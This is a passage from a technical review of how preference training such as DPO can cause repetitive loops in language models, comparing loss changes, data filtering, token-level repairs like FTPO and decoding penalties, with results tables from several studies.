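5. Change the suspected cause and generate again. For a shared shift, subtract the offset from the final hidden state, and try a random vector of the same length as a control. For a lost ability to stop, raise the end token's logit until its probability at reference endings returns to the earlier level, and check that answers don't break off early. If the loops continue after either change, that mechanism isn't sustaining them.

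## Changing preference training to prevent collapse

Researchers have proposed many changes to preference training that might prevent loops, but few measured how often their models looped. Most wanted to stop likelihood displacement or improve answers, so they judged their methods by log-probabilities and win rates, which are only indirect evidence about repetition.

### Holding up the chosen response

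The most direct remedy is to add a term to the loss that depends on the responses' actual probabilities as well as the gap between them. The loss then rises when both responses become less likely together. There are three common versions:

$$\text{NLL term:}\quad -\lambda \log \pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)$$

$$\text{DPO-Positive:}\quad \lambda \max\big(0,\ \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)\big)$$

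$$\text{N-DPO:}\quad \lambda \left(\log \frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x) + \bar\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x) + \bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)^2$$

The constant λ sets the strength of each term. The NLL term is the SFT loss on the chosen response, so it always pushes that response's probability up. DPO-Positive adds a penalty only when the chosen response is less probable than under the reference model. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) introduced N-DPO, which is meant to keep the pair's combined probability at its original level. The bar over π means the probability is adjusted for length, making it roughly the probability of a typical token in the response.

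Suppose a typical token starts with a probability of 0.4 in the chosen response and 0.3 in the rejected one. If training changes these to 0.5 and 0.2, the total is still 0.7, so N-DPO and DPO-Positive add nothing, while the NLL term keeps raising the probability of the chosen response. If training changes them to 0.3 and 0.1, all three terms counteract the drop.

Li and colleagues added each term to their ranking loss and trained Llama-2 on the driving lists for 1,512 steps, three times their base number.

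| Added term | Released mass on one token | Degenerate answers | Held-out pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLL term | 70.6% | 2.0% | 97% |
| N-DPO | 78.1% | 18.0% | 96% |
| DPO-Positive | 81.4% | 24.3% | 96% |

In a run of about the same length without any of these terms, one token took 74% of the released mass, so the terms made almost no difference to that measure. But 96% of answers were degenerate after only 504 steps of training without the terms, so all three greatly improved the visible output.

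The two measures differ because Li and colleagues measured the released mass along existing rejected responses, but counted degenerate answers in text that the models wrote themselves. The NLL term makes each token of a chosen response likely, so a model that starts a good answer tends to stay on text where the well is weak. The well can remain on text that the model would rarely write. Li and colleagues also found that the NLL term can move the well to positions after the answer, where the term has no effect. Users won't see such a well if the answer ends normally, but a model that fails to produce its end token could reach it.

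N-DPO and DPO-Positive probably protect the model's own text less than the NLL term does because both can be satisfied when probabilities return to their starting levels. Llama-2 started as a base model that had not learned to write these answers, and the NLL term keeps training the model to produce the answer even after probabilities return to those levels.

This was a hard test because the ranking loss keeps pushing responses apart much further than DPO does. When Im and colleagues added their term to a length-normalised DPO loss on UltraFeedback, the likelihood of the chosen responses stayed roughly the same throughout training. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they found that a few tokens caused much of the displacement under DPO. Most tokens changed by less than 2.5 nats, but the worst-hit token in a response typically fell by about 10 nats. N-DPO mainly reduced these extreme drops. It also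 raised the model's AlpacaEval 2 score by a relative 20% or more, which is good evidence about answer quality but little evidence about loops.

Lai and colleagues' work on therapy models gives the NLL term some further support. Training with CPO, which includes such a term, left repetition below the SFT level. But the term may only delay the concentration of probability on one token. When Li and colleagues trained OLMo-3 with the NLL term for six times the base budget, one token still took more than 80% of the released probability mass.

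### Weakening the push on rejected responses

If the damage comes from pushing rejected responses down, another option is to push less hard. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected response's log-ratio by a factor $f$ slightly below 1:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\, r(y^+) - f\beta\, r(y^-)\big)$$

This small change makes the loss sensitive to a shared fall in likelihood. If the two responses' log-probabilities both fall by 100 nats, the standard DPO margin doesn't change. With $f = 0.95$, the same fall shrinks the margin by 5 nats (before multiplying by β), so the loss rises. With $f = 1.05$, the margin grows by 5 nats, so training can lower the loss just by making both responses less likely. That may be why Llama-3-8B soon wrote unreadable text when Yang and colleagues tried $f = 1.05$.

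Their own explanation uses gradient entanglement. In the earlier example, the squared gradient lengths were 1 and 4 and the dot product was 1.5, so the chosen response lost 0.5$C$ in one DPO step. Multiplying the rejected gradient by $f$ changes the result to $C(1 - 1.5f)$. With $f = 0.6$, the chosen response gains 0.1$C$, but the margin grows only half as fast as under DPO. With $f = 0.95$, the chosen response still loses about 0.43$C$.

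With a factor of 0.95, the typical probability Llama-3-8B gave to a token in held-out chosen responses was about 22%, compared with 5% under DPO. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, a factor of 0.9 raised the score from 6.51 to 6.74, but 0.5 lowered it to 6.12. Yang and colleagues remark that DPO's answers tended to be longer and less meaningful, but they didn't measure repetition.

DPO-Shift did much less in a comparison by Mouiche and Bahi, who trained Pythia-410M on Anthropic-HH. They proposed a method called Gate-DPO, which weakens the push only when a rejected response is already improbable. It replaces the constant $f$ with a gate:

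$$g = \sigma\big(50\,(s - 0.10)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the probability of a typical token in the rejected response. The gate is 0.92 when $s$ is 0.15, 0.5 when it is 0.10 and 0.08 when it is 0.05. The gate also slows the growth of the margin, so the weight on the pair stays higher and training keeps raising the probability of the chosen response for longer.

The table shows changes from the SFT model, in nats. IPO trains the model towards a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one, and Cal-DPO pulls the responses' scores towards fixed targets.

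| Method | Margin | Chosen responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| SFT on both responses, then DPO | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

The smaller margin can't fully explain Gate-DPO's result. IPO reached the same margin, yet unrelated responses lost over five times as much log-probability as with Gate-DPO. Gate-DPO also made chosen responses more likely in all eight combinations of model and dataset that Mouiche and Bahi tried. But the method needs a suitable threshold. When they combined it with SFT on both responses and lowered the threshold to 0.03, the gate hardly acted on Pythia-410M, and the log-probability of chosen responses fell by 5.42 nats.

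Mouiche and Bahi's results are strong evidence that the gate reduces squeezing, but weaker evidence that it improves answers. Judges preferred the gated models in 52% to 69% of comparisons, which used only 30 prompts. Nobody has yet shown that the gate prevents loops.

Luo and colleagues changed the optimiser instead of the loss. Their method, logits-SAM, first moves the output matrix $W$ a tiny distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It computes the gradient there, then uses that gradient to update the original weights. In their simplified theory, this changes the factors for the residual along a direction of curvature λ to

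$$1 - s(\lambda + \rho\lambda^2) \;\text{ when pulling up}, \qquad 1 + s(\lambda - \rho\lambda^2) \;\text{ when pushing down}$$

where ρ reflects the size of the trial move. With ρ at 0.5, the harmful growth slows by 5% where the curvature is 0.1 and by 25% where it is 0.5, so the method acts most strongly where squeezing is worst.

Logits-SAM adds only 2% to 3% to training time. On a summarisation task, it raised Pythia-2.8B's win rate against the SFT model from 84.2% to 89.6%. On Anthropic-HH, the rate rose only from 70.5% to 72.3%, and it fell to 65.5% when the trial move was too large. As with the gate, the evidence covers probabilities and answer quality.

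### Larger β and shorter training

With a larger β, the loss stops pushing preferred and rejected answers apart at a smaller gap. Li and colleagues trained Llama-2 on UltraFeedback with the per-token loss and found that it collapsed onto one token within the base budget when β was 0.2 or less. When β was 1 or 10, it did not collapse this way, but its answers became strings of unrelated words.

It may also reduce quality. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* tuned DPO over β values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and selected 0.01. By the demand formula, that setting pushes responses ten times further apart than the usual 0.1 does.

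Stopping training earlier has more direct support, because SimPO produced few degenerate answers in Llama-2 after three passes over the data but many after nine. On the driving lists, ranking accuracy levels off after 300 to 500 steps, so stopping there should sacrifice little accuracy. This would have prevented the collapse of OLMo-3, which occurred only in a run three times the base length, but it would have been too late for the Llama-2 run that trained all the weights and collapsed at step 250.

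A lower learning rate mainly delays collapse. In that kind of training, Llama-2 collapsed when the sum of the learning rates over all steps reached about 0.00017, whether the peak rate was 0.000001 or half that. Using smaller adapters also changed when the model collapsed, but not whether it did.

### Leaving out common tokens

Llama 3's masking and TD-DPO both reduce the training pressure on tokens that the two responses share. The frequency-masking method in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* chooses the tokens more simply. It counts tokens in 4,000 training pairs and gives each token type $v$ a fixed weight:

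$$w(v) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } v \text{ makes up more than 0.2\% of all response tokens} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

DPO then adds up the log-ratios of the remaining tokens, while the masked tokens stay in the model's context. About 50 token types pass the threshold, including "the", commas and line breaks. With Llama 3's tokenizer, these types made up 36% of the tokens in held-out responses and 47% of the overlap between chosen and rejected responses.

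Frequent tokens carry little information about which answer is better. A reward model given only these tokens matched human preferences 51.7% of the time, barely better than chance, compared with 61.4% when given only the other tokens. Masking the frequent tokens made the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses less alike at every checkpoint tested, which should reduce entanglement.

Output quality improved at the recommended threshold but was sensitive to it. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

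| Token types masked | Length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary DPO) | 50.4% |
| About 25 | 48.2% |
| About 50 | 53.1% |
| About 100 | 42.7% |
| 50 chosen at random | 50.2% |

Masking 25 types hurts, masking 50 helps and masking 100 hurts badly, which is an odd pattern. The gain at 50 is probably real, because it also appeared in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but anyone using the method on new data should test several thresholds.

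Nobody measured repetition here either. The masks for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 do include an end token, so the method could protect a model's ability to stop, depending on response length. An answer normally has one end token, which makes up more than 0.2% of the text only if responses average fewer than 500 tokens. With longer responses, the mask would omit the end token and leave it unprotected.

### Changing the training pairs

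On-policy pairs contain fewer improbable rejected responses, so they should cause less squeezing, as Ren and Sutherland argue. But displacement can still occur. It was severe in Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, which used on-policy pairs.

Another way to make rejected responses less improbable is to include them in SFT. Before DPO, Ren and Sutherland trained one model on both the chosen and rejected responses and another on only the chosen responses. They then had two AI judges compare the models' answers. The table shows how often each judge preferred the model trained on both.

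| Epochs of DPO | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

The extra SFT made the model slightly worse before DPO, as one would expect from training it on the answers people liked less. The benefit appeared only during DPO. Ren and Sutherland also noticed fewer degenerate answers, but gave no counts.

Mouiche and Bahi's retest was less encouraging. Chosen responses lost as much probability as under ordinary DPO. Unrelated responses lost less in total than under DPO, but more for each nat of margin gained (2.3 nats, compared with 1.9). Much of the apparent protection may therefore come from learning the preference less strongly. The method also seems unwise when the rejected responses are harmful, since SFT would teach the model to write them.

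Filtering removes the preference pairs most likely to cause displacement. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, removing pairs with high CHES scores preserved refusals better than adding an SFT (NLL) term to the loss. So although the NLL term did well against visible degeneration, it is not the best protection against every kind of displacement.

Luo and colleagues repeated a version of this experiment with Gemma-2B-IT, using CHES scores to remove half the pairs. The model refused 72.3% of harmful test prompts before training and 70.8% after DPO without filtering. With filtering the rate was 78.5%, and adding logits-SAM brought it to 87.7%. DPO did far less damage here than in the original experiment, so this was an easier test. Filtering takes little compute, but it discards data, and no one has checked whether the remaining pairs cause fewer loops.

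### Controlling the hidden shift

Li and colleagues act directly on the common-mode offset $\bar b$. They start with centering, their name for subtracting the offset before scoring the rejected responses, as in the experiment described earlier. Because the offset can still grow, they add one or both of these penalties:

$$\lambda_{\text{norm}}\,\lVert \bar b\rVert \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lambda_{\text{loud}}\;\kappa \log \sum_v e^{(W\bar b)_v/\kappa}$$

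The norm penalty keeps the offset short. The loudness penalty is a smooth version of the largest lift the offset gives any token, with κ controlling the smoothing. If an offset raises one logit by 24 and another by 3, this penalty is close to 24, so training has to reduce the larger lift. With the loudness penalty, the offset in Llama-2 grew to a length of 116, but its largest lift stayed below 4.

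On the driving data, the full recipe also includes the NLL term. Li and colleagues tested it on four base models, training each for at least the length at which that model had collapsed without the recipe.

| Model | Penalties | Multiple of base budget | Released mass on one token | Degenerate answers | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Loudness | 3 | 19.8% | 6–12% | 95% |
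| Mistral-7B | Both | 1 | 14.6% | 3.0% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Both | 3 | 8.0% | 1.7% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Both | 3 | 13.0% | 6.7% | 96% |

A well did not form, and the token that gained most was an ordinary one, such as the full stop. Ranking performance usually fell by less than two percentage points. The largest drop was 3.1 points, in Gemma-2-9B with the loudness penalty, and using both penalties reduced that drop to 0.3 points.

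The plain NLL term did surprisingly well on Llama-2. It left 2.0% of answers degenerate, against 6% to 12% for the full recipe, and ranked pairs slightly better. The recipe's clear advantage is inside the model, where it cut the share of released probability mass going to one token from 71% to 20%. That could matter if a model continues past its answer or trains for much longer, but Li and colleagues didn't show that the recipe gives users fewer loops than the NLL term.

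The NLL term also seems to provide most of the recipe's benefit to answer quality. On UltraFeedback, a reward model preferred the recipe's answers to the base model's on 65% of prompts. The win rate was 64% with the NLL term alone, and 17% with centering and the loudness penalty but no NLL term. Reducing the NLL term's weight from 1.0 to 0.1 lowered the recipe's win rate to 52%.

In OLMo models trained for six times the base budget, the loudness penalty alone moved the well to a related token instead of removing it. Adding the norm penalty removed the well, but about half of the freed probability went to premature punctuation and end tokens, which could cut answers short. Penalising the residuals as well solved this problem in OLMo-3, but in OLMo-2 the probability moved to families of related words and to rare tokens.

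### Choosing a fix

If a loss keeps pushing responses far apart, adding the NLL term is the best first choice because it is simple and greatly reduces visible degeneration. Models trained with ordinary DPO rarely loop when answers are long, so the main reason to make any of these changes in that case is to improve answer quality. The table's rates of degenerate answers come from the runs by Li and colleagues.

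| Fix | Target | Evidence on repetition | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLL term | Chosen response's probability | 2.0% degenerate in Llama-2 | A well may remain after the answer |
| N-DPO | Pair's combined probability | 18.0% degenerate in the same test | Weaker protection than the NLL term |
| DPO-Positive | Falls in the chosen response's probability | 24.3% degenerate in the same test | Weaker protection than the NLL term |
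| DPO-Shift | All rejected responses | Indirect: probabilities and quality scores | Smaller margin; quality falls if the push is too weak |
| Gate-DPO | Rejected responses that are already improbable | Indirect: probabilities and a small win-rate test | Smaller margin; threshold may need tuning |
| Logits-SAM | Growth along high-curvature directions | Indirect: probabilities, win rates and refusals | 2–3% more training time; one more setting to tune |
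| Larger β | Size of the gap that the loss demands | Prevented wells, but not incoherent text | May weaken preference learning |
| Shorter training | Accumulated change | SimPO on Llama-2: 0.7% after three passes, 28% after nine | Safe length varies by model |
| Frequency masking | Common tokens | Indirect: benchmarks and gradient similarity | Quality falls at other thresholds |
| On-policy pairs | Improbable rejected responses | Indirect: theory and answer quality | New answers to generate and judge |
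| SFT on both responses | Improbable rejected responses | Fewer degenerate answers, but no counts | Teaches the model worse answers first |
| CHES filtering | Pairs likely to cause displacement | Indirect: refusal rates | Discards training pairs |
| Centering, penalties and NLL term | Common-mode offset | 1.7–12% degenerate across four models | Up to 3.1 points of ranking accuracy; several settings to tune |

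## Repairing a model that already loops

Preference training can remove loops as well as cause them. If the rejected response in each pair is a looping answer and the chosen one is a normal answer to the same prompt, training makes the loop less likely. DPO on such pairs reduced looping in the document transcribers and agents described earlier, as well as on general requests and software documentation.

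### Looping answers as rejected responses

Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, searched an archive of their models' answers for two faults. A "cycle" is an answer that repeats itself until it fills the model's context. A "repetition" is a passage of more than 20 characters that appears at least seven times, or one of more than 100 characters that appears at least twice in a row. They matched faulty answers with clean ones to make about 40,000 pairs, and kept only those in which both answers were about as probable as the model's typical writing. This left 7,000 pairs for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6,000 for a 29-billion-parameter one.

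| Model | Cycles before DPO | Cycles after | Repetitions before DPO | Repetitions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 2.19% | 0.42% | 11.7% | 3.55% |
| 29B | 9.41% | 2.42% | 20.43% | 8.71% |

The test requests tended to provoke repetition, so these rates are higher than ordinary users would see. DPO reduced repetition in both models but left a good deal of it in the larger one.

*Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* reports larger reductions in a model that documents banking software. The researchers made rejected responses by repeating a line 2, 4, 8 or 16 times. After DPO, looping fell from 60% to 2% in lists of method calls, from 45% to zero in code for diagrams, and from 13–30% to zero in descriptions of business rules. Each test had only 25 to 30 cases, so a single case is more than 2% and the percentages are approximate, but the drops are too large to be chance.

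Pushing these looping answers down doesn't cause squeezing, probably because squeezing is worst when training rejects improbable text, and the model already assigns looping answers a high probability. Kutalev and Markoff's filter removed pairs with improbable responses, which should have reduced the risk of squeezing.

Training on a whole looping answer is inefficient. A step of size $s$ lowers the rejected token's logit by $s(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability. At the start of the loop, the repeated token might have a probability of 0.6, which gives a reduction of 0.4$s$. Deep in the loop, at a probability of 0.999, the reduction is 400 times smaller. This is a good reason to concentrate training on the start of the loop.

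### Correcting the token that starts the loop

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS & RePAIR*, tested how much a loop depends on its first tokens. They found the outputs in which a Llama model had looped, replaced the first two tokens of each loop with other likely tokens, and let the model continue. The share of repetitive outputs fell from 5.9% to 0.7% with top-p sampling and from 26.6% to 10.8% with greedy decoding. Many loops therefore depend on one or two token choices, although about 40% of the repetitive outputs under greedy decoding remained repetitive.

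Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO) trains a model to make a different choice at that point. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, developed it to stop models overusing stock phrases and names, such as "Elara" for characters in stories. Liquid AI then adapted it to loops and called the result Antidoom. It works as follows:

1. Generate answers at a low temperature, using prompts that tend to cause loops, and run a loop detector on them.
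2. In each looping answer, find the first token of the first repeat, where the model begins to copy itself. This is the rejected token.
3. Choose up to 20 other tokens that the model considered plausible at the same position. Using several avoids replacing one overused token with another.
4. Remove some of the examples that have the most common rejected tokens. In an early version of Liquid AI's 2.6-billion-parameter model, "the" started 11% of loops, and "So", "Alternatively" and "Wait" were also common. Suppressing such useful words too strongly harms reasoning.
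5. Train the model at that one position to prefer the chosen tokens, while keeping its other logits close to their starting values.

*Jais 3* gives the loss for the last step. Its first part compares the logit $z_c$ of each token in the chosen set $C$ with the logit $z_r$ of the rejected token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} w_c \log\!\big(1 + e^{\varepsilon - (z_c - z_r)}\big), \qquad w_c = \operatorname{clip}\!\Big(\frac{\varepsilon - (z_c - z_r)}{\varepsilon},\, 0,\, 1\Big)$$

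The clip function keeps the weight $w_c$ between 0 and 1, and ε is 2. The weight is 1 while the chosen token is less probable than the rejected one. It falls to 0.5 when the chosen token's log-probability is higher by 1, and to 0 when it is higher by 2, so training stops widening the gap. At that point the chosen token is about 7.4 times as probable as the rejected one.

The second part penalises changes from the starting logits $z^{\text{ref}}$. Here $T$ contains the rejected token and all the chosen ones:

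$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tether}} = 0.4\,\operatorname*{mean}_{v \notin T}\big(z_v - z_v^{\text{ref}}\big)^2 + 0.05\,\operatorname*{mean}_{v \in T}\max\!\big(|z_v - z_v^{\text{ref}}| - 0.5,\ 0\big)^2$$

The logits of tokens in $T$ can move by up to 0.5 without penalty, and the loss penalises movement beyond that only lightly. It penalises any movement in the logits of the rest of the vocabulary. A shared shift in the hidden state would move many of those logits at once, so this penalty should discourage it, at least at the positions used in training.

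### Results in eight models

Liquid AI reports that Antidoom cut looping from 10.2% to 1.4% in its own model and, under greedy decoding, from 22.9% to 1% in Qwen3.5-4B. Liquid AI both developed the method and measured these results, so the Jais 3 team's separate use of it is valuable. That team applied FTPO to six models after SFT and before reinforcement learning, then tested them at temperatures of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 on 3,061 prompts held out of the FTPO training data.

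| Model size | Loop rate after SFT | After FTPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 31.1% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 3.7B | 15.9% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| 7B | 14.1% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| 32B | 6.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 36B | 9.9% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| 375B | 5.4% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Average | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

This is the best evidence for any of the repairs, because the test was large and the same settings worked in models of very different sizes. The further fall during reinforcement learning is less surprising, since some of the rewards penalised repetition and answers that hit the length limit.

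The true rates of looping may be somewhat higher. The Jais 3 team measured loops with Liquid AI's strict rule, which misses many repetitive outputs. The team had also used this rule to select its training examples, so FTPO could have removed the kinds of loop that the rule detects and left others. But FTPO also raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average score on Arabic tests by about two points, which suggests a real improvement.

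### How far to push

Liquid AI stops FTPO early, once the chosen tokens beat the rejected token in 35% of cases, because longer training tended to damage the model and often created new loops. Stopping there typically cut loop rates from 20–30% to 1–2%. Even then, a round of training can reveal other tokens that start loops, so Liquid AI sometimes finds new examples and trains again.

Paech and colleagues compared FTPO with DPO on the same single-token pairs in Gemma-3-12B, aiming to remove overused phrases rather than loops. Under DPO, writing quality fell sharply once the model preferred the chosen token in more than 40% of pairs, whereas under FTPO the model could reach nearly 100% with little damage. In a run with 8,000 unwanted phrases, DPO lowered a writing-quality score from 67.8 to 54.6, while FTPO left it at 67.5. Paech and colleagues say the damage from DPO and from banning tokens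 outright included severe repetition.

The demand formula helps explain DPO's result. For a one-token response and a β of 0.1, it gives a demand of 50 nats, all at a single position, while FTPO needs a lead of only 2. Raising β to 1.0 lowers DPO's demand to 5 nats, and in the experiment this reduced the damage but also removed fewer phrases. This supports the idea that DPO can push too hard on short answers. Squeezing is a less likely cause here because the chosen and rejected tokens follow the same text, so the cancellation described earlier applies.

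FTPO without its limits also seriously damages the model. Paech and colleagues changed one setting at a time and trained until the model preferred the chosen tokens in 95% of cases.

| FTPO setting | Writing quality | Unwanted phrases removed |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.8 | 0% |
| Default | 67.9 | 84.5% |
| Required lead raised from 2 to 16 | 19.6 | 98.2% |
| No penalty on chosen and rejected tokens | 39.7 | 94.5% |
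| Stronger penalty on those tokens | 69.7 | 55.9% |

Requiring a lead of 16 ruined the writing even with the other penalties still in place, so the size of the required lead matters as much as choosing the right token.

### Older training methods and RePAIR

Unlikelihood training, introduced in 2019, adds a loss that lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared in the text. A stronger version also penalises repeated phrases in text the model generates. The method discourages even the repetition that good writing needs.

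Xu and colleagues tried to target harmful repetition more precisely with DITTO, which trains on single sentences copied over and over. Let $p_n$ be a token's probability in copy $n$ of the sentence. The loss is

$$-\log\big(1 - |\,p_n - \lambda p_{n-1}|\big)$$

With λ at 0.5, a token that had a probability of 0.8 in one copy should have 0.4 in the next and 0.2 in the one after, which reverses self-reinforcement. Half of the training updates use ordinary text, so the model can still learn that names and set phrases recur.

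Xu and colleagues compared the methods on Wikipedia text with greedy decoding. MAUVE measures how closely generated text resembles human text overall, where 1 is the best score.

| Training | Repeated 4-grams | Repeated sentences | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.2% | 14.5% | 0.34 |
| Unlikelihood, tokens only | 28.3% | 7.4% | 0.57 |
| Unlikelihood, tokens and phrases | 7.6% | 0.05% | 0.48 |
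| DITTO | 22.0% | 2.85% | 0.77 |
| Human text | 1.1% | 0.01% | – |

The stronger form of unlikelihood training removed the most repetition, but its text often had little to do with the prompt. Human judges preferred DITTO's text in 65% of comparisons between the two. Xu and colleagues also found that after unlikelihood training, a sentence still became more probable each time it was repeated, whereas after DITTO its probability fell quickly. A model can therefore show little repetition in ordinary output and still get stuck if a loop begins.

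Lee and colleagues tested these methods on pruned models, which are models with parts of the network removed to reduce the computing resources they need. Pruning and then fine-tuning a Llama model raised its repetition rate from 5.9% to between 12% and 15% with top-p sampling. Their own method, RePAIR, returns to the point just before the first repeat and has the unpruned model write a new continuation. Training then raises the new continuation's average log-probability per token relative to the looping one's until the difference reaches a set margin.

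In the pruned Llama-3.1-8B, 7.3% of outputs were repetitive after ordinary distillation from the unpruned model. Adding unlikelihood training lowered this to 5.4%, DITTO to 5.3% and RePAIR to 2.2%. On instructions, unlikelihood training raised repetition from 2.0% to 3.1%, while RePAIR lowered it to 0.6%. However, RePAIR had an advantage because it could learn from corrections that a stronger model wrote at the points where the pruned model failed.

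A separate comparison with DPO left out distillation:

| Training | Repeated 4-grams | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 9.68% | 23.05 |
| DPO | 6.53% | 23.29 |
| RePAIR | 5.53% | 23.72 |

DPO reduced looping about three-quarters as much as RePAIR did, and the DPO-trained model predicted ordinary text slightly better. Focusing on the start of a loop seems to help, but the advantage here is modest. The comparison doesn't test FTPO directly, because RePAIR trains on everything after the loop's starting point rather than on a single token, as FTPO does.

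### Changing the decoding instead

Decoding remedies change how the software picks tokens from the model's scores. They need no training and are quick to try. But they leave the model's own distribution unchanged, so the loops can return when someone runs the model with other settings. Subtracting the common-mode offset during generation has the same drawback.

**Temperature.** Before FTPO, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.6 reduced looping in the 7-billion-parameter Jais 3 model from 18.8% of answers to 7.7%. Raising the temperature helps less once a loop's tokens are nearly certain, and Liquid AI saw substantial looping even at 0.67. A higher temperature also makes poor token choices more likely. After Antidoom removed most loops, Liquid AI's two test models scored best close to greedy decoding and worse near a temperature of 1. Part of the usual benefit of a higher temperature in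 reasoning models may therefore come from avoiding loops.

A repetition penalty lowers the score of every token that has already appeared, regardless of how often, while a frequency penalty grows with each use. Ginart and colleagues found both unreliable in reasoning models. Long answers use spaces, full stops and common words thousands of times, so a frequency penalty eventually makes these tokens unusable. The model then repeats one token until its penalty grows too large, moves to another and repeats that.

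A repetition penalty worked better at moderate strengths but still left up to about 4% of answers degenerate at low temperatures. At the highest strength tested, 62% to 87% of QwQ-32B's answers to a set of hard science questions were degenerate. A strong penalty can also make text end too early. With GPT-2 XL, Zhu and colleagues got better text by penalising only tokens from the last 100 positions and adjusting the end token's score to prevent early endings.

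In the production study, a presence penalty of 1.2 reduced loops in business rules from 9 of 30 cases to none, and the quality score rose by 2%. At 2.0 there were still no loops, but quality was 5% below its starting level. The penalty did not fix the lists of method calls or the diagrams. A correct answer may need the same word many times, and the penalty discourages those repeats as well as loops. In diagram code, for example, every "if" needs its own "endif", and in a table every row uses the same separators.

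Ginart and colleagues based the LZ penalty on a compression algorithm that looks for repeated strings in recent text. It penalises a token more when that token would extend a longer match, and less when the earlier copy is further back. Tokens absent from the last 512 positions get the largest relative boost. In tests on mathematics and science questions, two reasoning models with the penalty almost never looped, even with greedy decoding, and their accuracy did not fall. The penalty slowed generation by 0.03% in a 32-billion-parameter model.

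At the strength they used, the penalty changes the logit gap between a token that continues a long repeat and an unused token by at most about 2.7. If those are the only two candidates and the looping token has a probability of 0.9, the maximum penalty makes the unused token more likely. If the looping token has a probability of 0.99, the same penalty lowers it only to about 0.87, so greedy decoding continues the loop. The penalty therefore seems to work mainly by stopping repetition before self-reinforcement makes it nearly certain.

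Ginart and colleagues expect the penalty to do worse when a user wants repetition, such as the letter "a" 100 times. They didn't test code or tables, where repeated strings are often correct.

**Beam search.** In the production study, 17 of 22 batch runs looped with greedy decoding. Beam search with five candidates still looped in 6 of 10 runs, but ten runs are too few to show that it helped. When the researchers set the search to stop as soon as it had five complete answers, none of 20 runs looped. Keeping five candidates took about five times as much memory for the text in progress as greedy decoding.

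Beam search worked much less well with GPT-2, where Zhu and colleagues found that it produced even less varied text than greedy decoding. The difference may be due to the tasks. A list of method calls has a natural end, so one of the five candidates may finish before the others loop, whereas the GPT-2 models were continuing articles with no obvious stopping point. Beam search with early stopping probably helps only when the model still assigns the end token a reasonable probability.

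**Rewinding.** When an unwanted phrase appears, the Antislop Sampler, also by Paech and colleagues, goes back to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and samples again. The same approach could suit loops, which software can usually detect only after they have begun. But frequent rewinding is slow. With lists of 1,000 to 8,000 phrases, it cut generation speed by 69% to 96%.

### Why the same loss can cause and remove loops

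DPO made Lai and colleagues' therapy model more repetitive but reduced repetition in Kutalev and Markoff's models. The loss had the same form in both cases, so the loss alone can't explain the difference. The therapy pairs didn't train the model to avoid repetition, and the updates also acted on words the two answers shared. In Kutalev and Markoff's pairs, which targeted loops, repetition was the main difference between the answers, and the rejected text was often text the model was already likely to write.

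The length of training also matters. With the same kind of training data, FTPO removed loops when it stopped early and created new ones when it ran too long. Whether preference training helps or harms therefore depends on which differences the pairs contain and how far the loss pushes the two sides of each pair apart, so a developer has to check both.

A successful repair doesn't show what caused the loops. In all six Jais 3 models, looping rose during SFT, from an average of 8.2% to 13.8%, and FTPO then removed most of it. The Jais 3 team had not yet run a preference stage, so those loops can't have come from one. FTPO acts on the point where a loop begins, so it can work regardless of why the model was likely to loop there.

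FTPO might still fail on a vocabulary well, but nobody has tested this. It takes its chosen tokens from those the looping model ranks highly. In a well, the same offset may have lifted several rare tokens, as it did in Llama-2, so some of the chosen tokens could be as bad as the rejected one. For a model in that state, it would probably be safer to go back to a checkpoint from before the collapse and retrain it with a weaker push or an NLL term.
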